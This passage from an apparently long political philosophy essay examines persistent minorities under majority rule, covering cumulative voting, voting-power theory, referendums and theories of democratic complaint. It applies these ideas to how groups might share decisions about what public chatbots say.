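The 2004 election supported the judge's reasoning. FairVote's *Cumulative Elections in Alabama (2004)* (2004), from a group that campaigns for proportional voting, puts the Black share of the voting-age population at 9.6 percent. Bobby Agee, the only Black candidate, won re-election with 10.86 percent of the vote, finishing second of twelve candidates. Earlier exit polls found that most Black voters gave Agee all seven of their votes and that some white voters supported him too. The system allowed a small group to win a seat with a little support from other voters,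 although the formula did not guarantee it.

Groups can also waste this opportunity. In the city of Guin, two minority candidates ran for the council. One took the last seat with 433 votes, while the other lost with 309. If their supporters had split more evenly, both might have lost.

*Minority Representation under Cumulative and Limited Voting* (Brockington, Donovan and colleagues, 1998) provides broader evidence from 96 elections in 62 places. Some used cumulative voting, and others used limited voting, in which people have fewer votes than there are seats. In the 28 elections where Black residents were the largest minority, their share of the seats was about 0.95 points higher for each extra percentage point in their share of the voting-age population, which is close to proportional. Black candidates won at least one seat in 25 of the 26 elections in which any stood. But only 11 of the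 28 elections used cumulative voting, and in those the increase was 0.60 points. The sample was too small to show whether limited voting worked better.

The results for Latino voters were less encouraging. Latino candidates won in 33 of the 47 elections in which they stood, but a larger Latino population did not reliably bring more seats. In 19 Texas elections, no minority candidate stood. Latino turnout was often low, and many Texas councils filled only two or three seats at a time, which raised the threshold to 33 or 25 percent. So a council that uses cumulative voting can still keep a minority out by filling only a few seats at a time.

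### The Voting Rights Act after *Callais*

Lawyers used Section 2 to win Chilton County's new system, but they can now do much less with it. On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana map that had created a second majority-Black congressional district. Section 2 remains in force, but a state's district map now violates it only if the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

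According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including partisan advantage. They must also show that party loyalty can't explain why Black and white voters support different candidates. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive would be nearly impossible.

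The ruling rejects much of what Guinier wanted from the law. Under the majority opinion, a Black Democrat in a Republican district may have no better legal claim than any other Democrat who keeps losing there. Guinier could answer that people who always lose because of their party still get no turn. But Louisiana's Black Democrats have allies in other states who sometimes win control of Congress, so they may be a persistent minority in Louisiana without being one in the country as a whole.

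Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after the decision. Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of those states in November's midterm elections, partly because Black turnout was very high, according to the election law scholar Travis Crum (Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). Crum doesn't know whether that turnout will last, and he expects the decision to matter more when states redraw their maps after 2030. State voting rights acts are among the few protections left, according to Wang (2026) in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*.

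Cumulative voting avoids the legal objection to drawing districts by race, because it needs no such districts. But it is difficult to get a majority to adopt it. Chilton County adopted it to settle a lawsuit, and future plaintiffs will probably have less power to force a settlement.

### Why a seat may not be enough

A minority can win a seat on a seven-member commission and then lose every vote six to one. Guinier warned, in a passage Karlan quotes, that electing Black representatives "may simply relocate to the legislature polarization experienced at the polls." The majority may also change the rules once a minority representative arrives. In *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Voting Rights Act did not require federal approval for changes that reduced the powers of Black county commissioners.

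Guinier therefore suggested using cumulative voting inside some legislatures too, so that members could put extra votes on the issues they cared about most. Suppose a commission decides ten questions at once, and each of its seven members has ten votes to spread across them. One member disagrees with the other six on everything and puts all ten votes on a school question. The other six need eleven votes to defeat her there, but they don't know which question she has chosen. Outvoting her on all ten would take 110 votes, and they have only 60. They can cover at most five questions, so she has a reasonable chance of winning the school question.

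She also considered, more tentatively, requiring more than a simple majority for some decisions or giving minorities a veto on issues critical to them. According to Boston Review, she meant cumulative voting as a remedy only for extreme cases of racial discrimination in local government. Opponents often missed this limit, but the limit also makes her proposals a weak answer to the national policy failures that worried her.

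### Would this harden racial blocs or paralyse government?

Critics accused Guinier of dividing the country into a racial "us" and "them". *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a New Republic review that defends her against the cruder attacks, makes this criticism more carefully. It argues that opinion is divided among both black and white Americans, even about crime and welfare, and that everyone belongs to many groups at once. The same person can always lose as a smoker but often win as a Catholic or a stockholder. The reviewer also complains that Guinier never explains when a group's permanent defeat is unfair, and says that groups that can't elect their own candidates may still win concessions by joining coalitions.

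The charge about race is a weak criticism of cumulative voting. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* argues that her reforms protect people with minority opinions, whatever their race, and avoid both racial districts and quotas. Voters form their own groups and can form different ones at each election, so no official has to decide who belongs to which group. A minority veto is harder to defend this way, because somebody has to decide who holds it and which issues it covers. The reviewer points out that people disagree even about which welfare policies are in Black Americans' interests.

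The New Republic warns that cumulative voting among legislators could cause paralysis and give too much power to small, intense groups such as the gun lobby. Boston Review raises the concern that a weaker national government would find it harder to tackle racial inequality. Briffault expects that outsiders would have to interfere heavily in legislatures to enforce Guinier's rules, though he agrees that a lasting division can make majority rule unfair.

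Guinier's defenders can point out that many democracies share power between majorities and minorities, and that the US Constitution already requires large majorities for some decisions. The danger also depends on which device a legislature uses. Under cumulative voting, a member who puts all her votes on one question has none left for the others, so she has to choose what matters most. A member with a veto gives up nothing by using it, so she can block everything it covers. Cumulative voting is therefore closer to taking turns, although the gun lobby could still use it.

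### Which AI rules could people share out?

Guinier's idea applies most directly to an AI value law that a majority has passed, such as the imagined statute that tests every public chatbot for traditional values. The religious minority that lost the vote could ask for a turn at deciding what chatbots say, though whether taking turns makes sense depends on the rule.

Some rules have to be the same for everyone because one exception would defeat them. If one community's chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, it would endanger everyone, even if all other chatbots refused. Other rules protect people from those who would like to opt out. The Illinois law on AI in hiring would fail the job applicants who most need it if employers who disliked its definition of discrimination could take turns using their own. Taking turns also doesn't work for plain facts, because a chatbot that gave the correct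 date of an election only in alternate years would be useless.

A minority that loses on a common rule can still have a turn on something else, and many questions about AI values can be divided by topic. The minority could decide how chatbots explain its fasts and marriage customs, while the majority decided most other subjects. This works when one group has a much stronger connection to the topic than anyone else, but not for abortion, because many groups have a serious claim to decide what chatbots say about it.

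Dividing decisions by period is harder. If the minority controlled every answer for one year in ten, developers would have to keep changing their models, and users would get different moral advice depending on the date. More practically, groups could take turns writing part of the test, or the minority could write a tenth of the questions every year. Elections already provide turns of a kind. A new president could revoke Trump's purchasing order, which no majority of legislators voted for. But these turns go to the two large parties, and a small group that neither party courts may never get one.

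Institutions can also make different choices. A public school and a religious school could use chatbots with different approaches to moral questions, while a benefits office applied the same rules to every claimant. Trump's order already distinguishes between institutions, since it covers only federal agencies.

The minority would also need some say in which questions it gets to decide. A majority could let it choose the wording of holiday greetings and keep every question the minority cares about, which would fail Guinier's standard of real inclusion. Suppose voters elect a seven-member board to write the test's reference answers. Under cumulative voting, a united minority with 13 percent of the votes could be sure of one seat, but its member might lose every decision by six to one. A simple method, related to the formulas for sharing out a series of decisions, is to give each board member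 a fixed number of votes to divide among the questions. This would let the minority choose its own priorities.

A veto would work badly here, because if every group could block answers it disliked, the board might approve only refusals on contested subjects. Chatbots would then no longer give the majority's view of the minority's faith, but they wouldn't give the minority's own view either.

Taking turns creates obligations for the minority too. Guinier didn't offer a theory of when citizens may disobey, but reciprocity suggests part of one. A community that has decided how chatbots explain its marriage customs can't fairly reject the majority's choices on other subjects just because it lost those votes.

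## Does an equal vote give equal power to a group that always loses?

A defender of majority rule can answer Guinier that all voters have equal power because every vote counts the same, and that people who always lose are just unlucky. Two well-known results in the mathematics of voting seem to support this answer, but both assume that people vote independently of one another, which members of fixed blocs don't do.

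### The best rule for a voter who can't see ahead

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a committee member should want if she has no idea what the committee will discuss or how the others will vote. The rule could require any number of votes to pass a motion, from one to all of them. Rae's answer was simple majority rule, which gives her the lowest chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. Taylor (1969) proved this result, known as the Rae-Taylor theorem, in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

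Suppose a committee has 101 members, each independently and equally likely to vote yes or no. A member's vote decides the outcome when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 percent of the time, and she then always wins. Otherwise the others have already decided it, and she agrees with them half the time. Her chance of winning is therefore 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5, or about 54 percent.

In general, if *d* is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, her chance of winning is (1 + *d*)/2. A simple majority makes *d* as large as possible, because an even split is the most likely result among the other 100 voters. If motions needed two thirds, her vote would matter only when exactly 67 of the others voted yes, which happens about once in 4,300 votes. Under that rule, she would win barely more than half the time. The advantage of majority rule also shrinks as the group grows. With a million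 voters, each wins about 50.04 percent of the time.

Over ten votes, an independent voter on the committee of 101 would expect to win five or six, and would lose all ten in only about one of every 2,300 such sets. In the town with fixed blocs of 60 and 40 people, the larger bloc wins all ten.

Yet residents of the divided town win 60 percent of the time on average, more often than the independent voter does. Suppose the town instead settled each question by drawing one ballot at random. The larger bloc would win 60 percent of the time and the smaller bloc 40 percent, but the average would fall to 52 percent. Somebody who didn't know which bloc she would belong to might therefore still choose majority rule, although the higher average doesn't help the 40 people who always lose under it.

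### How often one vote decides the result

The Banzhaf measure, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed in the 1960s, defines voting power as the chance of casting a decisive vote, meaning one that would change the result if it were changed. The measure assumes that everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side, so each member of the committee of 101 has a score of about 8 percent.

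The measure is good at showing where power differs from vote share. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh imagines a council where three disciplined parties hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes. The largest party always decides, so it scores one and the other two score zero, even though the second party has three times as many votes as the third.

This measure gives every resident of the divided town the same score if each counts as a separate voter, but it gives the larger bloc all the power if each bloc counts as one voter. The usual calculation treats residents separately and ignores how they vote. That suits somebody drafting a constitution, who wants rules that don't favour anyone in advance. But it can't detect a persistent minority, because whether a group is a persistent minority depends on how people vote.

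*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) describes an alternative, called a posteriori voting power, which weights each possible combination of votes by its actual probability. Abizadeh's case against majority rule depends on measuring power this way.

### Abizadeh's case for unequal procedures

Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, accepts that majority rule formally treats voters equally, but argues that it can still leave them with unequal power. He argues that democratic equality therefore sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism.

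The essay *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021) explains his argument that, under representative government, giving voters as much power as possible often conflicts with giving them equal power. Suppose nine people decide a question by referendum. On Banzhaf's assumptions, each has a 27 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. If they instead form three districts of three, each electing one representative, that chance falls to 25 percent, and four of the nine can get their way by winning two districts by two votes to one. If one district has five voters while the others have three, each voter in the larger district has only a 19 percent chance.

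The essay replies that districts cause this problem, not representation itself. A country could elect its whole parliament from a single national constituency. Federalism also divides voters into districts, so it is an odd remedy. This seems right, and in any case the argument about districts does little to explain why a permanent bloc is unfair.

Equal treatment doesn't require majority rule. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues (2021) found many other rules that give all voters identical roles. Under some of them a tiny part of the population can win, though never fewer people than about the square root of its size, or 1,000 in a population of a million. But a minority gains from such a rule only if its members are distributed in the right way. For example, suppose nine voters are divided into three equal districts, and the side that wins the most districts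 wins the vote. Four people win if they are spread two, two and none across the districts, but lose if they are spread two, one and one.

Abizadeh's other argument, about what he calls the power of numbers, is that a voter can exercise power even when her vote isn't decisive. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) gives the example of three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. Any two of them could have done it, so none was decisive, but each helped to kill the victim. Similarly, each of 60 people who vote for a law helps to pass it, even if it would have passed without her vote.

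People in the same social position also tend to want the same things. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people speak one language and 40 percent speak another. If a member of the larger group wants more money for schools in her language, most of her group will usually agree. If circumstances had led her to prefer spending the money on roads, they would probably have led the others to prefer it too, and she would still have won. A speaker of the smaller language can expect to lose either way. On Abizadeh's view, the speaker of the larger language has more power, although neither can tell anyone else how to vote.

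Giving the minority heavier votes wouldn't fix this. In the town split 60 to 40, the smaller bloc keeps losing until each of its members has more than one and a half votes, and then it wins everything. Fixed blocs need some way to divide the decisions, as federalism does by letting a region run its own schools. But regional borders also create new minorities. For instance, a French-speaking region in Ontario would contain English speakers who might now always lose.

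*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* reports Abizadeh's view that members of a persistent minority may be justified in ignoring the majority's laws if nothing corrects the inequality in power. The essay objects that democracy lets a majority get what it wants and was never meant to correct this inequality. On this view, a minority that disobeys has given up on democracy, however good its reasons. Christiano would reject this, because he thinks majorities have authority only when their decisions treat everyone as equals. Even on his account, the minority still has to show where the inequality lies.

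### Would you still win if you changed your mind?

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023), Ingham and Kolodny agree that persistent minorities have a serious complaint, but deny that each member has less voting power. They imagine a country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters that repeatedly holds referendums on white supremacy. All the white voters support it and all the Black voters oppose it.

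They ask what would happen if one person switched sides while everyone else voted as before. A white voter who switched would join the losing side and contribute nothing to the result. A Black voter who switched would join the winning side and contribute almost exactly as much as each white voter does now. So even if we accept Abizadeh's view that non-decisive votes contribute to results, the two voters have practically the same power.

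Abizadeh instead has to suppose that if one white voter had opposed white supremacy, some shared cause would have turned the other white voters against it too. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it involves an earlier change that would explain the changed vote.

Ingham and Kolodny argue that this is a bad way to measure power. In one example, a man named Jones prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. If he hadn't prayed, the forecast would have been dry and it probably wouldn't have rained, but this doesn't give him power over the weather. In another example, a boss threatens to sack anyone who votes for a union. If a worker had voted for it, perhaps the boss would never have made the threat, and everyone else would have voted for it too. It would be cruel to tell her that she therefore has the power to help create a union.

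They also give an example with five voters in which a person who usually loses has more power than one who usually wins. Voter 1 wins 30 percent of the time, when voters 2 and 3 join her against voters 4 and 5. The rest of the time, she loses four to one. Abizadeh's measure gives a vote on the winning side a score of 1 if three people voted that way, 3/4 if four did and 3/5 if all five did. A losing vote scores zero. Voter 5 wins 70 percent of the time and always prefers the option voter 1 opposes. Holding the others' votes fixed, a vote for the option voter 1 prefers has an expected score of 0.30 if she casts it and 0.225 if voter 5 does. For the option voter 5 prefers, the expected scores are 0.72 for her and 0.525 for him, so voter 1 scores higher on both options.

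This example covers fewer real cases than it seems to. With these scores, voter 1 comes out ahead on both options only if she wins more than 3/23 (about 13 percent) of the time. A group that wins that often isn't a persistent minority in the strict sense. The referendums on white supremacy are better evidence, because the Black voters in them never win.

Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that democracies should try to equalise power of this kind. Swing voters have more of it than loyal party supporters, and few people think that violates equality. Someone can even lose power by thinking for himself. Suppose three people always vote together, so that each contributes a third of every result. If one starts voting independently while the other two stay together, then on Abizadeh's kind of comparison his expected score falls to a sixth and theirs rises to two thirds. It would be strange if he had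 a duty to keep conforming for the sake of equality.

In 2025 Abizadeh defended a broader idea of power. He describes a small business owner who can't move abroad but benefits from low taxes because the government fears that other owners will leave. If business owners came to want higher taxes to pay for education, the government would raise them. This owner causes none of this, but Abizadeh says he has power because policy follows the wishes of people in his position. A person who merely benefits from an old water system has no such power, since the pipes would still supply water if she wanted kombucha instead.

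The example doesn't remove the difficulty. If the business owner alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. He looks powerful only if we assume that the other owners change their minds with him. Ingham and Kolodny seem right about individual voters, but policy still follows one group's wishes and not the other's, whatever we call this advantage.

The minority could still complain, as Ingham and Kolodny mention, that its members never get what they want, that the resulting laws may oppress them, or that the majority has more power as a group. This inequality between groups explains the grievance of a pure persistent minority, which an oppressive law doesn't, and it fits Guinier's argument for taking turns. It helps the minority on Viehoff's theory only if that theory can compare blocs as well as individual citizens.

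Abizadeh suspects that resentment is inappropriate towards people whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences, but says we may still ask them to help prevent the problem. So a minority can fairly ask members of the majority to change the voting rules without blaming them for being numerous.

### Can frequent referendums break up the losing side?

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution to the problem of persistent minorities*, argues that holding more votes by simple majority would solve this problem without federalism. A French speaker may also be a tenant, a farmer or a Catholic, and she will have different allies in a vote on rents than in a vote on farm subsidies. Stojanović thinks no group will always lose if people vote often enough on separate questions. Purely representative systems hide these shifting alliances, because citizens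 vote only on who should govern.

The argument allows for a minority that loses every vote in which its identity is at stake. Suppose a fifth of all referendums divide people by language, and the smaller group loses all of these. If its members win half of the others, they still win 40 percent of all referendums. How often real votes divide people this way depends on how far a country's social divisions overlap.

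Switzerland is a good place to test this because it has clear divisions of language and religion and has held far more national referendums than any other country, as Diskin, Eschet-Schwarz and Felsenthal explain. The Swiss government's *Past votes* counts 330 days of national voting since 1848. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024), voters had decided 666 proposals by March 2024, half of them in the previous 39 years, which is more than eight a year over that period.

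French speakers make up less than a quarter of the population and would always lose if the two main language groups always opposed each other, but the groups don't always do so. Swissinfo reported that the researcher Shin Alexandre Koseki mapped 30 years of results by municipality and found that the divide between French- and German-speaking areas had become less important. Big cities in different language regions increasingly voted alike. This supports Stojanović's claim that voters have more than one political identity.

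But we can't tell from a weaker language divide how often French speakers win. Koseki also found growing polarisation between the big cities and French-speaking regions on one side and the German-speaking suburbs and countryside on the other. If the suburbs and countryside have more voters, French speakers can still lose even with the big cities as new allies. In 1992 most French speakers wanted to join the European Economic Area, but 50.3 percent of Swiss voters voted against joining.

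Success also depends on what a group wants from a referendum. According to the Statistical Office, Swiss voters had accepted only 11 percent of popular initiatives, which are constitutional amendments that citizens propose. Someone who opposed every initiative would have won 89 percent of those votes. A minority that mainly wants to keep things as they are may therefore do well under this system, but one that needs a change will find it much harder to win.

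Swiss religious minorities have lost some of the votes that mattered most to them. In 1893 voters banned the slaughter of animals without stunning, which made kosher slaughter illegal. In 2009, 57.5 percent voted to ban new minarets. Jewish and Muslim citizens may often have been in the majority on taxes or pensions, so they aren't necessarily persistent minorities, but they had little chance of winning these two votes. Silagadze's *Referendums and minorities* describes the wider research as inconclusive about whether referendums mainly reduce or expand minority rights.

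Switzerland doesn't rely on simple majorities alone. An initiative needs a majority of the cantons, the country's federal states, as well as a majority of voters, as the *List of Swiss federal referendums* explains. The political scientist Wolf Linder told Swissinfo that federalism was meant to protect Catholics and French speakers. The cantons also run most schools, so French speakers rarely have to win a national vote on what their children learn. Switzerland's relative success with its language groups may owe as much to federalism as to frequent voting. The cantonal requirement doesn't protect every minority, since the bans of 1893 and 2009 both met it. It most helps minorities that are a majority in some cantons, and Jews and Muslims are not a majority in any.

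Frequent referendums might work badly where language predicts votes on most issues. *Do I want it if we'll lose it?* (Niessen, Mueller and Reuchamps, 2025) discusses Belgium, which has held no national referendum since 1950. That year, most Dutch speakers voted for the return of King Leopold III and outvoted the French speakers, most of whom opposed it. If later referendums had split the same way, French speakers would have lost those too.

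### How a party can win with policies most voters reject

Stojanović's claim that elections can hide majorities on particular issues is better supported. In an extreme case, known as Ostrogorski's paradox after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky, a party can win an election even though most voters disagree with it on every issue.

Suppose a freely elected parliament will decide how chatbots discuss assisted dying, religion and national history. The Strict Party wants tight rules on all three subjects, while the Open Party wants loose ones. Voters fall into five groups of equal size, and each person votes for the party they agree with on most of the three subjects.

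| Group | Assisted dying | Religion | History | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| B | Strict | Open | Strict | Strict |
| C | Strict | Strict | Open | Strict |
| D | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| E | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The Strict Party wins with 60 percent of the vote and passes all three laws, although 60 percent of voters oppose each one. Groups D and E lose on all three and so look like a persistent minority, but they would win all three in separate referendums. Groups A, B and C would then each win one question instead of two.

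Separate votes wouldn't help D and E if groups A, B and C were a true bloc that wanted strict rules on every subject. D and E would lose all three referendums, just as they lost the election. So one way to tell whether a group's defeats come from party programmes is to check how it would do on each question separately.

### Should people vote on AI values one question at a time?

Deciding each question in a separate referendum would help people whose views don't fit either party's programme. A religious voter who wants chatbots to speak respectfully about her faith may also want them to discuss government failures frankly. In an election she may have to give up one to get the other, but in two referendums she can vote for both.

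A referendum could hurt a small group that cares intensely about one question. Suppose a community with 10 percent of the voters wants to choose how chatbots explain its marriage customs, and the other 90 percent mildly prefer a single national answer. The community will lose the referendum, but in a close election a party may promise to let it choose in exchange for its votes. The party benefits only if it doesn't lose more supporters elsewhere than it gains, a condition that often failed in the racially divided districts Guinier described.

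A referendum on one AI value law may still combine many questions. If voters have to accept or reject a whole test with hundreds of approved answers, it could pass even though most people dislike many of the answers. Parliament could divide the test by subject and let voters decide each part. But it can't keep dividing the test indefinitely, because few people want to vote on hundreds of answers, and majorities on related questions can contradict each other. For example, voters might decide that chatbots must treat all religions alike and also that they must present one religion's account of marriage as correct.

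Trump's purchasing order has a weaker connection to majority opinion than any of these votes would, because no majority of legislators voted for it. The 2024 election that allowed him to sign it was also about prices, immigration and much else, so his victory doesn't show that most Americans share the order's idea of neutrality. It also doesn't show that people who dislike the order are a minority on that question, let alone a persistent one.

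## Does every group that keeps losing have a complaint?

A segregationist party and a party of French speakers could each win 8 percent of the vote in elections and lose every vote in parliament for fifty years. Both would fit the definition of a persistent minority, but most people would say that the French speakers have a serious grievance and the segregationists have none. Christiano's requirement that every significant group have some minimum input doesn't obviously explain the difference, because neither group has any input.

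Part of the explanation may be that segregationists also care about taxes, hospitals and roads. If they often win on those issues, they lose persistently only on race. But even if no other party would deal with them and they lost on those issues too, it would still seem wrong to give them a turn at deciding where Black people may live.

### Who voted, and whose rights were at stake?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who voted for the losing side, from a topical minority, the people whose rights or interests the decision is about. When white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote their Black colleagues, the two minorities coincide, and Waldron thinks talk of majority tyranny fits cases like this best. But the two groups often differ. Many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them, and both Black and white Americans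 disagree among themselves about affirmative action.

If parliament votes to stop landlords refusing Black tenants, the segregationists are the decisional minority. But the tenants are the topical minority, and they have won with the help of white allies.

On Waldron's view, someone who loses a vote on rights can complain of tyranny only if she can also show that the decision was wrong about somebody's rights and that it wronged her. Even members of a topical minority can be mistaken about what rights they have. Waldron mentions American Bolsheviks as a group whose constant losses don't entitle it to special protection. He worries more about groups that share so few interests with outsiders that they can't build coalitions, especially where the majority is hostile to them.

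Waldron admits that the distinction is imprecise. A segregationist landlord will say the law is about him too, since it restricts his choice of tenants. The distinction also leaves out the pure persistent minority. Waldron holds that people do not suffer tyranny merely because their opinion loses, provided the winning opinion takes proper account of their interests. If the majority does this for the French speakers every time, they suffer no tyranny in his view, but they can still object that the same people always decide what their interests are.

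### Bad luck or somebody else's will?

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls groups like the French speakers "sticky minorities." A summary of his work published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, describes a sticky minority as one that the majority consistently outvotes, which limits its power over policy. The standard example is a religious or ethnic minority that never gets into government. The summary adds that nobody needs to regret that the Ku Klux Klan is a minority.

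Pettit distinguishes influence from control. A man waving his arms in a junction influences the traffic, because drivers brake and swerve, but a police officer making signals controls it. A sticky minority can have influence without control, because its protests may disrupt the government's plans without ever moving them in the direction it wants.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) argues that someone who interferes with you on your own terms doesn't dominate you. If you keep taking expensive weekend trips, you might give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only at a week's notice. When she refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, she interferes with you, but on terms you set. Nobody can set personal terms for a state, since it governs everyone else too. Citizens can at most share equally in controlling it, through a system of influence that is open to all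 of them and that all can accept.

He then offers a test of whether they have enough control. Suppose a council rezones your street and your house loses value. If the system works, you can regard the loss as tough luck, like storm damage. If it doesn't, you have reason to resent the decision as the act of a will that has you in its power. *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, a seminar handout (Pettit, 2025), states more exactly that losers have no reason for resentment if the system forces every decision to register and balance rival claims, including their own.

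The test is whether a group has reason for resentment, so the segregationists' fury doesn't show that they have a complaint. Pettit argues that anyone who wants special control over the state is trying to dominate other people. In a passage that Ingham (2015) quotes in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, Pettit also says the state need not satisfy "fanatics or zealots who insist on special treatment" for their religion or ethnicity. The French speakers aren't asking for special treatment if they want schools in their own language, because the majority already has schools in its language.

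Bad luck probably doesn't explain why the French speakers keep losing. One lost vote on school funding may be bad luck, but a long run of defeats needs an explanation, just as a coin landing tails fifty times in a row would, even though the defeats don't prove that the system ignores their claims.

Ingham raises a difficulty that affects them more than the segregationists. Pettit wants government to move in a direction that everyone willing to live on equal terms actually accepts, but his model of democracy only stops government from breaking principles that everyone shares. Suppose a government prefers policy C to A, and A to B. Two citizens share a principle that rules out C, so the government chooses A, although the second citizen thinks only B is right. She then replaces the shared principle with a stricter one that allows only A. Both citizens still reject C, but no longer on the same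 principle, so the government may now abandon A for C because she has come to support A.

The example is artificial, but the gap matters to any group with unusual convictions. If only the French speakers hold a principle, it never restrains the government, even when everyone debates sincerely.

Failing Pettit's test also has different consequences from failing Christiano's. Pettit thinks citizens of a legitimate state who oppose its laws must contest them within the system, which can include breaking a law openly and accepting the punishment. If the state is illegitimate, they may seek to replace the regime, unless doing so would harm others too much. But he thinks the duty to obey a particular law depends mainly on whether the law is fair and helps people coordinate. French speakers under a state that dominates them would still have to obey a sensible speed limit.

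### What should decide whether a loser has a complaint?

The segregationists' view is unreasonable, but a test that rejects complaints on that ground needs a judge, and in a democracy the judge will usually be the majority or someone it appoints. Majorities have often found minority religions unreasonable. Unreasonable people can also have good complaints about other matters, such as an unfair trial.

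Whether a group has a complaint might instead depend on how much it has at stake. Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, defines an entrenched minority as a group whose interests consistently conflict with the majority's, and adds that it can't expect to change the majority's mind. On this account, people should obey democratic laws only while the results meet a minimum standard of equal consideration, and entrenchment is evidence that they don't. But high stakes can't be sufficient for a complaint, since slave owners stood to lose fortunes through abolition. Greenaway could rightly reply that equal consideration includes the interests of the enslaved, but then whether a group has a complaint depends mostly on how its interests compare with other people's.

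Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, looks instead at the kind of group that loses, focusing on "marginalised ascriptive groups", communities that the wider society partly excludes because of an inherited identity, such as a culture or ethnicity. This covers many language minorities but not a movement that people join because they agree with it. Religion fits less neatly, because a convert chose her faith but her neighbours may exclude her just as they exclude people born into it.

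It may be more useful to ask why the group keeps losing. The majority may have heard its case many times and found it wrong, or may never have needed to listen. Outsiders can look for evidence, such as whether the majority has ever changed a bill after hearing from the group, and whether the group loses even when giving way would not hurt the majority at all.

What the group wants to do with its power also matters. The segregationists want to rule other people, while the French speakers want to run their own schools. But a group that asks only to be left alone can still have power over others. Segregationists who want just a whites-only town of their own would still keep other people out of its houses and jobs. A religious community that runs its own schools has power over children, including those who will later leave the faith. And many decent causes involve ruling others, since a ban on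 child labour binds employers who oppose it.

The last two considerations, why the group loses and how it would use more power, seem to matter most. A group has a strong claim to more say if it loses because the majority can ignore it, and if it could have that say without lowering anyone else's standing. The segregationists fail the second condition on housing, but they might meet both on bus routes. If every other party votes down bus services for their villages purely to punish them, they have a fair complaint about the buses.

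### What protection costs

Every protection for groups that lose votes takes some power from the winners, and the groups that get this protection are often not the weak ones. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out in *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) that limits on majorities benefited slaveholders and, later, defenders of racial segregation in the American South. The segregationists in the hard case therefore have real predecessors, who sometimes won.

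Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that a majority should not be able to take away individual liberties, including speech, conscience and the vote, or undermine the democratic process itself. Juan Perón won Argentina's presidency fairly in 1946, and his party took 109 of the 158 seats in Congress. That majority then impeached three of the five Supreme Court justices and made it a crime to "disrespect" the government. Limits that prevent a majority from doing such things strengthen democracy.

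Levitsky and Ziblatt think a majority should be able to win elections and pass ordinary laws. In Thailand in 2023, the Move Forward Party assembled a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats, but 250 senators appointed by the military also voted on the prime minister, and the party's candidate lost. The US Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills, is a milder case. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such rules may encourage compromise, but object that they give one party's minority a veto over everyone.

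Levitsky and Ziblatt discuss the political scientist Barry Weingast, who defends stronger limits on majority rule. He argues that powerful minorities will overthrow a democracy that threatens their vital interests, as Chilean landowners helped to do in 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt answer that people made similar predictions of ruin when Britain extended the vote in 1867 and curbed the House of Lords in 1911. Weingast's argument also has little to offer French speakers with 8 percent of the vote and no army. By his reasoning, groups deserve protection in proportion to the damage they could do.

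Levitsky and Ziblatt's scheme also offers little to groups that keep losing. A majority that respects their rights and runs fair elections has stayed within its proper domain, even if it outvotes them on every ordinary bill. Levitsky and Ziblatt's argument is strong against giving such a group a veto over national laws, but weaker against letting the French speakers run their own schools, because that leaves the majority free to run everyone else's.

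Another danger is that a small movement will win power without majority support. *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024) describes how factions can capture a party when the candidate with the most votes wins its nomination, even without a majority. Suppose a party has the support of 55 percent of the electorate, and 40 percent of its supporters are segregationists. If two rivals split the other supporters equally, the segregationist candidate wins the nomination with the backing of 22 percent of the electorate, and then wins the election if the party's voters stay loyal. A country that gives losing groups vetoes should expect such a faction to use them too.

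### Four disputes about AI

Suppose a majority in a freely elected parliament passes a law on what public chatbots may say. Four groups that have lost such votes before lose again.

One group wants chatbots to deny to everyone a genocide that courts and historians have documented. Its view is unreasonable, and the group loses because people have seen the evidence. The survivors and their families are the topical minority, and they have more at stake than the deniers. On Pettit's test, the group can attribute its defeat to bad luck, provided someone had to consider its evidence before rejecting it. If the law also banned its members from publishing their own views, they might have a complaint about free speech, but they would have it even if they won every other vote.

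The tests give different results for the second group, a religious community that believes the Earth is a few thousand years old and wants only its own school's chatbot to say so. It isn't trying to rule outsiders, and it may care deeply about passing on its faith. But the claim is false, and it is in the pupils' interest to learn geology. The chatbot could explain what the community believes and also give the scientific evidence, which would meet part of the request without deceiving the children.

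A third group, also religious, wants chatbots to describe its marriage customs fairly. Here the decisional and topical minorities are largely the same people. The group has an obvious stake in how employers, teachers and its own children understand it, and its request is reasonable if it wants accuracy and not praise. If officials wrote the approved answers without consulting the group because no party needed its votes, its members would have good reason to see those answers as imposed on them.

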